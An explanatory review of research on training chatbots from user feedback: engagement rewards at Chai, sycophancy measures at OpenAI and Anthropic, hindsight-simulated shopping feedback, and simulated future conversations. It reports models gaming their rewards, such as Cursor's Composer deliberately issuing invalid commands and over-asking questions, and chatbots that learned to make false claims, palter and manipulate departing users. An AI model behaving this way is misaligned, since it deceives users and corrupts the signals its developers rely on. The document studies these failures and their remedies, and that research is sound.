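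The second remedy used GPT-4o mini to veto harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In booking assistance, vetoes stopped the model from inventing bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o mini was worse at detecting that kind of steering. In therapy talk and political questions, vetoes removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

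The researchers instructed the simulated users how to behave, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues call the action-advice set-up unrealistic because its users have a good experience after making the harmful choice. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried to optimise over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, so long-term manipulation remains largely untested.

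The simulation does show that if some users can be led to approve of harmful replies, and the model can recognise them, it can learn to exploit this through ordinary training. Earlier safety training didn't prevent it. Trying the same thing on vulnerable people would be unethical, so simulation may be the only practical way to study the most serious cases. The GPT-4o update was a cruder failure, obvious to many users within two days. A routine sycophancy test would have been more likely to catch it than a model that misbehaved with one user in fifty.

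### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy with a reply but not why. People often explain in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and added feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

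Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), turns these conversations into pairs of replies for DPO. It does so in two ways:

- **When the user gave feedback**, the model rewrites its earlier reply accordingly. If the user had asked for figures, the rewrite includes figures. Training then favours the rewrite over the original, so the feedback arrives one turn late but applies to a specific reply.
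- **When there was no feedback**, the model writes 64 replies to the request. A reward model scores them with the help of a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from past conversations, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used OpenAI's o3 to compare its replies with ChatGPT's originals. Given each user's history, o3 estimated which reply that user would rate higher. It chose the starting model's reply over ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the model trained on rewrites and 52.5% for the model trained on personalised scores. In a study of ten people, participants preferred the two trained models' replies to the starting model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, respectively.

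Training on new replies that the model produced without seeing the original reply or the feedback still raised the win rate to 47.3%, so about two thirds of this improvement was possible without the users' comments. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard instruction-following test with no user history, personalised scores gave 77.9% and ordinary ones 77.0%.

Filtering mattered much more. People sometimes gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests, so Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that their reward model scored below the original and applied a further check on quality. The rewrites improved the win rate by more than 20 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. So even in the best case for learning from users, their feedback worked well only when another reward could override it. OpenAI's primary reward was supposed to provide a similar check.

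The study doesn't show whether RLHI increases or reduces sycophancy, because none of its main evaluations measures it. A judge that imitates users' ratings would favor flattery if the users did, and a summary of someone's preferences could teach a model what that person likes to hear. The design includes a safeguard, perhaps unintentionally, because the conversations were already recorded and the model couldn't influence what users wrote next. Users had been responding to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its replies with ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so the feedback didn't always concern the reply being corrected. Jin and colleagues expect large further gains from continually retraining a model on its own live conversations. That would remove the safeguard and bring the method closer to the repeated rounds that Williams and colleagues studied.

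### How companies have used feedback since

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, already trains its coding model, Composer, on live users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns these responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits became 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

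Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It came to ask too many questions, the opposite of what Laidlaw and colleagues feared, and the share of its replies containing edits fell until Cursor corrected the reward.

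Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people who are trying to get work done object to it quickly. This is a fair point about code, since users can run it and Cursor usually gets their feedback within an hour. It applies less well to advice about a marriage or a business, where a user may be pleased with a bad answer for months. Other researchers have tried asking for ratings of a shopping adviser only after the result of the purchase was known.

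OpenAI still uses feedback from users and tracks whether they come back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also made sycophancy part of the reward for its next model, scoring replies in conversations like those on ChatGPT and training on the scores, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large reductions, but a sycophancy score is another proxy, and a model trained on it may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects.

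Many users disliked GPT-5's cooler tone, and OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. In December 2025, as competition from Google grew, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Wall Street Journal report. He gave topping LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, as an example of success. In votes from that site, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a marked preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

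Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described drawing test cases from thumbs feedback. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written statement of how Claude should behave.

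To test the result, Anthropic had the new model continue real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the thumbs buttons. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Anthropic cautions that other things changed between the two models, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement.

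An earlier test of the same kind shows why it is hard to rely on users' approval. Anthropic had its models take over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users. It toned down the pushback in Opus, which still did very well in the company's other sycophancy tests. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably also have favoured less pushback. Neither the ratings nor the transcripts record what people did with the advice, so Anthropic has suggested interviewing users afterwards.

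## Companion chatbots selected for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company can learn something about a reply from whether the user writes back, even if the user doesn't rate it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai turned this signal into a reward and used it to choose what its chatbots said.

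Chai Research's real aim was user retention, which it calls its "north star" and defines as the share of new users who send at least one message on the 30th day after joining. Training on retention directly would be slow. Testing one version of the chatbot takes a month and thousands of users, and yields a single percentage for all the replies they received. If the version is bad, some of those users never return. Chai therefore used conversation length as a fast proxy.

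### A fixed rule for dividing credit

Under Chai's rule, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. In a conversation with $N$ replies, the label for reply $i$ is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In an invented example, a user investigates a museum theft with a fictional detective. After the sixth reply, the user's bus reaches their stop and they put the phone away.

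| Reply | What the chatbot does | Later user messages | Label, K = 1 | Label, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the theft | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Loses the plot and describes the theft again | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Introduces a guard as a suspect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Reveals that the guard's alibi is false | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Lets the user question the guard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Has the guard name an accomplice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

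With $K = 1$, the rule attributes the end of the conversation to the sixth reply, although the user left because of the bus. With $K = 3$, it also attributes the ending to the fourth and fifth replies, although the story was getting better. Either way, the second reply counts as engaging because the user put up with it. The rule treats the last $K$ replies as responsible for the ending and all the earlier ones as good, without estimating what each reply contributed. But it gives Chai a label for every reply within one conversation instead of after a month.

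Much of the error from outside interruptions, such as a user's bus arriving, is random because they affect dull and gripping conversations alike. Chai could average over this error because it had 50 million partial conversations. Each ended in a chatbot reply and included a record of how many messages the user sent afterwards. Chai used this data to train a reward model, based on the small language model GPT-2, to estimate the probability that a user would continue.

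Other errors are systematic. Users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day, so the limit ended some long conversations, and the chatbot's last replies in them were marked down. Each reply is a separate example, so people who talk for hours supply far more of the data than people who leave quickly. Goodbyes are a more serious problem. If a user says good night and the chatbot wishes them a good sleep, the user leaves and the reply gets a 0. If the chatbot instead says it has a secret to share first, the user will probably answer, and the reply gets a 1.

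### Selection without retraining

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that the company had trained further on novels and other literature. Chai used best-of-$n$ selection with $n = 4$, so the app sent whichever of four replies the reward model scored highest. Choosing among four replies is far milder than the optimisation that ruined the Reddit summaries. The scores never changed GPT-J's weights, so the model was no more likely to write an engaging reply after millions of conversations than before. Irvine and colleagues saw best-of-$n$ selection as a first step towards training with PPO.

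Selection can still change what users see. Suppose 5% of GPT-J's replies to a goodbye try to keep the user talking, and the reward model always prefers them. Four candidates will include at least one such reply $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, of the time, so users will see these replies almost four times as often. With 16 candidates, the figure is 56%. Irvine and colleagues tried 16, and conversations grew by a further 13.6%. They stayed with four because extra candidates cost more and can slow the app down, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

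### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its reward models by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without one. Most tests measured conversation length over about twelve hours. To measure retention, the company followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The study's abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and that retention rose by more than 30%. The largest increase in length in the detailed results is 54%, part of which came from switching to another version of GPT-J.

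The retention figure comes from a test that compared continuation with a second label, whether the user pressed retry. The retry button in Chai's app makes the chatbot replace a reply, and Chai Research reports that users press it for about 20% of replies. Like a thumbs rating, a retry applies to a single reply, so there is no need to divide credit among several.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
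|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had come back without a reward model, about 13% would have come back with one trained on the combined label. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The label that lengthened conversations the most also improved retention the least. A reply that keeps someone talking for two more messages may give them no reason to return next month, whereas a retry is a deliberate sign of dissatisfaction. But all three reward models reduced retries by a similar amount, so this explanation is a guess. Irvine and colleagues normally ran a retention test only if a reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length. If they had done so here after testing the continuation label, they would not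 have learned that the other two labels brought more users back.

The length figures, which were Chai's main measure, also leave out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500.

### Engagement as the goal

Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot for casual conversation exists to be engaging and entertaining. On this view, rewarding engagement is no more suspect than judging a novel by whether people finish it. In Latent Space's interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, argues that users can easily switch to a rival app, so they stay only if the experience is better. He also thinks that interacting with a chatbot is healthier than scrolling through videos,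 and says that people with depression or eating disorders have told the company it helps them. He says a typical session lasts 90 minutes.

The argument works well for a detective story, but many people use companion chatbots for something else. Beauchamp himself says the first chatbot on Chai that people wanted to talk to was a therapist, after others offering news and recipes had failed. People's use of the rival app Character.AI is similarly mixed. Just under 12% of 1,131 users gave companionship as their main motive, but slightly over half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

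Beauchamp's argument also assumes that people stay because they like what they are getting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this with 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they sent 3.6, enough on average to count as engaging under Chai's rule with $K = 3$. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity partly explained why people stayed after this message, and anger partly explained the extra messages after more possessive farewells.

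De Freitas and colleagues also used simulated users to test five popular companion apps, including Chai. On average, the apps gave manipulative answers to 37.4% of goodbyes. Chai had the lowest rate, at 13.5%, so there is no sign that its reward had made it unusually manipulative. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using an app, which fits Chai's finding that longer conversations don't necessarily mean more returning users.

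Retention has a similar weakness over a longer period. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a personal relationship with the user or avoid one. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet these versions left people sadder when conversations ended and keener on AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and Chai's measure would count such a user as a success if they returned on day 30.

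A continuation reward might also favour messages that express romantic interest or friendship. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their conversations tended to go on much longer after such messages. The messages may have prolonged the conversations, or they may have come from users who were already absorbed. In either case, Chai's rule would label a chatbot's declaration of love as engaging, because the rule records only that the user carried on.

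### Heavy use and wellbeing

In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who chose to use a chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, which is evidence against using engagement as a proxy for users' wellbeing (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often.

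Longer studies of companion apps have the same limitation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so losing touch with friends could have led to heavier use. In the earlier survey that Stanford HAI describes, intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, while intense users who found their use meaningful or took pride in it did well.

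A more recent experiment did control use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by about 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the break. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change.

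This study is the best evidence that using a chatbot can cause loneliness, but it provides little evidence about companion apps, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. It also doesn't show that each extra hour does harm. People who used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from stopping, although people with older accounts did. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers.

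Experiments that give people a chatbot for support have mixed results. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, relationship-seeking versions did not improve emotional or social health. A chatbot designed for wellbeing did reduce loneliness among students in another trial, so chatbots can help when their makers design them to. These results are a strong reason not to treat engagement as a sign of benefit, but they are not strong evidence that companion chatbots harm most of their users.

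### From thirty days to three hours

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It adds a measure of the average time each visiting user spends on the app, but this would also rise if a chatbot made it harder to say goodbye.

In the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp says that waiting 30 days for a result is too slow and that Chai has cut the wait to about three hours. Chai shows each new model to 5,000 users, who rate it. With ratings, the company at least learns directly what users think of the chatbot, instead of inferring it from how long they stay. But three hours is only long enough to collect first impressions, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots had lost more than half of their early advantage by the end of the month.

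## A shopping adviser judged after the purchase

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on feedback from simulated customers. Some customers judged the chatbot straight after the conversation, and others after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but made purchases worse, while training on later feedback improved both. The researchers also simulated the purchases and what customers learned afterwards, so training didn't have to wait for real deliveries.

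In a typical scenario, a customer is choosing between three televisions and can see only their prices. The chatbot also has a list of eight features for each one, although a feature is sometimes unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios also wants the lowest price. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one of the televisions or leaves without buying.

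Liang and colleagues score the result with a measure they call true utility:

- **No purchase** scores 0.
- **A product that fails the requirement** scores −1.
- **A product that meets the requirement** scores 1 if the customer doesn't mind about price. Otherwise it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who wants the lowest price gets a utility of 1 from the first and 1,438/1,860, or 0.77, from the second.

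In one test, the televisions cost $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816, and none had 8K resolution. The best possible utility was therefore 0. A chatbot that had learned from immediate feedback told the customer that the two cheaper models had 8K. The customer bought the cheapest, pleased to have saved $465, and got a utility of −1. A chatbot that had learned from later feedback said that none of the three qualified, and the customer bought nothing.

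### Foresight and hindsight

A customer who rates the chatbot before the television arrives has to predict how the purchase will turn out. The prediction depends on what the chatbot has just said, so the chatbot can get a better rating by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic.

Liang and colleagues express this with two values. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what they now believe about the televisions. Let $s$ be the state of the world, here the features that the televisions really have. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the customer acts as someone in state of mind $z$ would. The foresight value averages this over what the customer believes, and the hindsight value averages it over what a separate model of the world predicts:

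$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The customer's beliefs, $b(\cdot \mid z)$, depend on the conversation through $z$, but the world model's distribution, $P^W$, doesn't have to. If the world model is a language model, the developer can keep the conversation out of its prompt. The chatbot then still affects the hindsight value, because $z$ determines what the customer buys, but it can't affect the prediction of how a given purchase will turn out.

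Suppose the false claim about 8K leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheapest television qualifies. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, while an honest answer that leads to no purchase is worth 0. Training on foresight value therefore favours the false claim. In hindsight, the false claim is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

### Training on simulated customers

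Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistant, decided what to buy, and gave feedback by choosing which of two stores had given better service, much as labelers chose between two Reddit summaries. Each choice covered a whole conversation, so the method did not divide credit among the replies. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and kept 1,000 for validation. They trained with both PPO and DPO, then tested the assistants on 1,200 further scenarios.

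In the immediate version, the customer chose between the stores without learning how the purchases turned out. With "partial hindsight", the customer first learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", they received full information about the outcome. The simulation covers what happens after a conversation, whereas some other methods simulate the rest of the conversation.

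The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 to match utility.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
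| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Customers would average a utility of −0.71 if price didn't matter, all of them bought something, and only one in seven got the feature they needed. Yet the customers with this average utility rated the chatbot about 4.9 out of 5 on the original scale. With partial hindsight, the PPO chatbot's rating rose during training but ended at about 3.8, so a developer who compared the chatbots by satisfaction would have chosen the one that misled its customers.

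The simulated customer was told to give the lowest rating to a chatbot that gave misleading or incorrect information and the highest to one that was clear and accurate. But a customer who can't see the features can't apply that standard, and better instructions wouldn't change that.

PPO also did significantly more damage than DPO under immediate feedback. PPO keeps generating new replies and raising their scores, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The greater damage would fit Gao and colleagues' experiments, where more optimisation against a faulty score eventually made the real result worse, although the two methods differ in other ways.

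*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that sycophancy comes from the preferences people express, not from a reward model's failure to learn them. The shopping experiment is consistent with this. The chatbot learned very well what pleased customers, and the remedy was to change what customers knew when they chose.

### What the chatbot learned to say

A follow-up by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the chatbot's false claims more closely. In each scenario, the researchers controlled the information in the chatbot's list about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that it did, before and after training on immediate feedback.

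| What the chatbot's list said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in this test, so when the chatbot claimed the feature, the list confirmed it 73% of the time before training and 39% of the time after. The 39% is only slightly better than the 33% a customer would get by ignoring the chatbot.

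Liang and colleagues estimated what the chatbot took to be true about the products from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the connection between those answers and what the chatbot told customers, and had not simply made it less accurate about the products.

Some of the damage came from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks. Before training, paltering lowered a customer's utility by about 0.49, controlling for other kinds of misleading language. After training, it lowered utility by 0.89, more than unverified claims did (0.53). A fact-checker who examined one sentence at a time could miss paltering, but a customer who learns that the product is unsuitable has a reason to give the chatbot a lower rating, however it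 misled them.

### A test with people

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Both versions were trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement and one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, then decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

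| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots nearly the same until they learned what they had bought. Higher first ratings went with higher utility for the chatbot that learned from hindsight, but there was no significant relationship for the one that learned from immediate feedback. The immediate-feedback chatbot made false claims in 80% of scenarios, and the hindsight chatbot made them in none.

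The differences in utility and regret are large, but the study is narrower than you might expect with 200 participants. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so participants in the same group and scenario chose from the same few replies. With only ten scenarios, one unusually bad reply could affect a tenth of a chatbot's results. Participants also had no money at stake and hadn't chosen the requirement themselves.

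A separate test compared the simulated customer, Llama-3.1-70B, with real people. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the model every time. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten could still happen by chance if the true rate of agreement were only 80%.

### Effects outside the shop

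A chatbot that learns to mislead shoppers might also become less truthful about other things. Liang and colleagues tested for this by running their models on standard benchmarks without further training. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out false answers, the hindsight models did better than the starting models, and the immediate-feedback models did worse. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on two other tests.

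| Test | Starting model | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Judging uses of private information (correlation) | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.664 |

HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up information, so guessing would score about 50%. Training on immediate feedback lowered the model's score to roughly that level on two of the three tasks. Training on hindsight feedback improved on the starting model by only one to four points. HaluEval doesn't test whether a model will avoid giving made-up information to a customer. These results suggest that training on immediate feedback can do some harm beyond shopping, but they are weaker evidence that hindsight makes a model more honest in general.

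The version of *RLHS* published in July 2026 extends the method to restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and reports substantial improvements over ordinary human feedback in both. Both settings are structured like the shop. A restaurant, for example, has eight attributes, such as its dietary options and the freshness of its fish, and each is present, absent or unspecified. The results show that the method isn't specific to televisions, but they don't test it on outcomes that are harder to check. *Machine Bullshit* reuses the shopping data and models to study the harm, so it isn't an independent replication of the remedy.

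### When the simulation is wrong

A simulated outcome is a prediction and may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate errors that don't depend on what the chatbot said, because the chatbot can't raise its reward by influencing them. Whether this independence is enough depends on the kind of error. Occasional random errors do little harm, as with the judges of health answers, because good purchases still score higher on average than bad ones.

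Suppose instead that the simulator is consistently too optimistic. A shop has one television, and its resolution is unspecified. In reality, 10% of such televisions have 8K, but in the simulator 70% do. Buying it has a simulated value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and a real value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Training will favour whatever persuades the customer to buy, and the most persuasive claim is that the television has 8K. The simulator had no access to the conversation, so the condition holds, but training still rewards a false claim.

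Hindsight therefore removes one reason to deceive, because raising a customer's hopes no longer raises the rating. The chatbot is still rewarded for changing what the customer does. That reward makes it a good adviser if the simulator is accurate, but if the simulator is biased, the chatbot learns to steer people towards whatever the simulator overrates, whether or not it does so honestly.

The experiments provide limited evidence on this point. In the January 2025 version of *RLHS*, "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome" after a purchase, and the main results are the same as in the later version. Those results therefore appear to show what happens when customers learn the truth, which is easy to arrange when the seller has a list of features. A more direct test replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which is much weaker and simulated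 outcomes less accurately. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. Moderate errors are evidently tolerable in this task, but the test doesn't show what a consistent bias would do.

Information can also be correct but incomplete. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $770 model and a $950 model both had them, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $950 model as the only one that qualified. The customer bought it and got a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. With partial hindsight, the customer would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that the cheaper model had them too, and so would have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure in which the chatbot withholds information, though its claim that only the $950 model qualified was false. Oracle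 hindsight should discourage this, but outside a simulation people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out.

### When outcomes take months

A customer can check a television's resolution on the day it arrives. The effects of advice about a job or an illness may continue for years, so the developer has to decide how much of the future to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on what is lost by stopping early. If the simulation covers $N$ steps after the conversation, the difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

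$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. The fraction of all possible value that lies beyond the simulation is $\gamma^{N+1}$. If each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a 30-day simulation leaves out up to 73% of it and a one-year simulation 2.5%.

This limit assumes that the simulated part is right, which becomes less likely as the simulation gets longer. If a simulator has a 95% chance of getting each month right, it gets a whole year right only 54% of the time. The errors probably won't be random. A language model that predicts what happens to people who leave their jobs may have been trained on far more text about those who succeeded. Liang and colleagues add that people value the same outcome differently, and suggest building simulations around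 individual users.

The alternative is to wait for the real outcome. A 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* proposed delaying human feedback as the remedy. Waiting avoids the simulator's mistakes but brings back the problems of late rewards. Many users will never report what happened, and the chatbot will have changed in the meantime. A developer could combine the two approaches by training on simulated outcomes and comparing a sample of them with real ones. A shop could do this within weeks using its records of returned goods. The developer of a career advice chatbot has no such records and would have to ask people months later what they did and how it went.

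## A writing assistant trained on simulated future conversations

CollabLLM, a training method from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, scores a reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation and judging how they go, whereas the shopping experiment simulated what happened after a conversation. The method was meant to correct models' reluctance to ask clarifying questions (Wu, Galley and colleagues, *COLLABLLM*, 2025), which Laidlaw and colleagues had blamed on ratings of single replies.

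In the writing task, GPT-4o mini simulated a user who wanted help with an article and had a particular result in mind, which the assistant couldn't see. The simulator's prompt contained a finished article from the website Medium and instructions to start with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". When the conversation ended, the researchers compared the assistant's document with the original article. They set up similar tasks in programming and mathematics.

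### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Let $m_j$ be the assistant's reply at turn $j$ and $t_{1:j}$ the conversation up to and including that reply. Let $f$ be one way the conversation might continue and $g$ the user's goal. The multiturn-aware reward for the reply is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\big]$$

$R^*$ scores a whole conversation, so the reward is the average score of the conversations that could follow from this reply. Wu and colleagues approximate $R^*$ with three terms:

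$$R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}$$

$S$ measures success at the task, using the BLEU score for articles. Counting the words shared with a reference article is less arbitrary here than it was for summaries, because the simulated user wants that particular article. The second term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. For articles, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens loses 0.2. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

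Unlike a real person, a simulated user can return to the same point in a conversation as often as the experimenters like. Each reply can therefore get its own score, rather than a share of a final score. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues simulated only the next $w$ turns. In their main experiments, they set $w$ to 2 and averaged over three simulated futures.

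In an invented example, a user asks for "something about giving up my car". They want a funny personal story for a cycling magazine but don't say so. The assistant could reply with an earnest draft about carbon emissions, or ask whether the piece should be personal and who will read it. Each cell shows task success, minus the token penalty, plus interactivity.

| | Writes a draft | Asks a question |
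|---|---|---|
| Scored at once | 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.54 | 0.00 − 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.49 |
| Future 1 | 0.28 − 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.49 | 0.36 − 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.96 |
| Future 2 | 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.34 − 0.11 + 0.70 = 0.93 |
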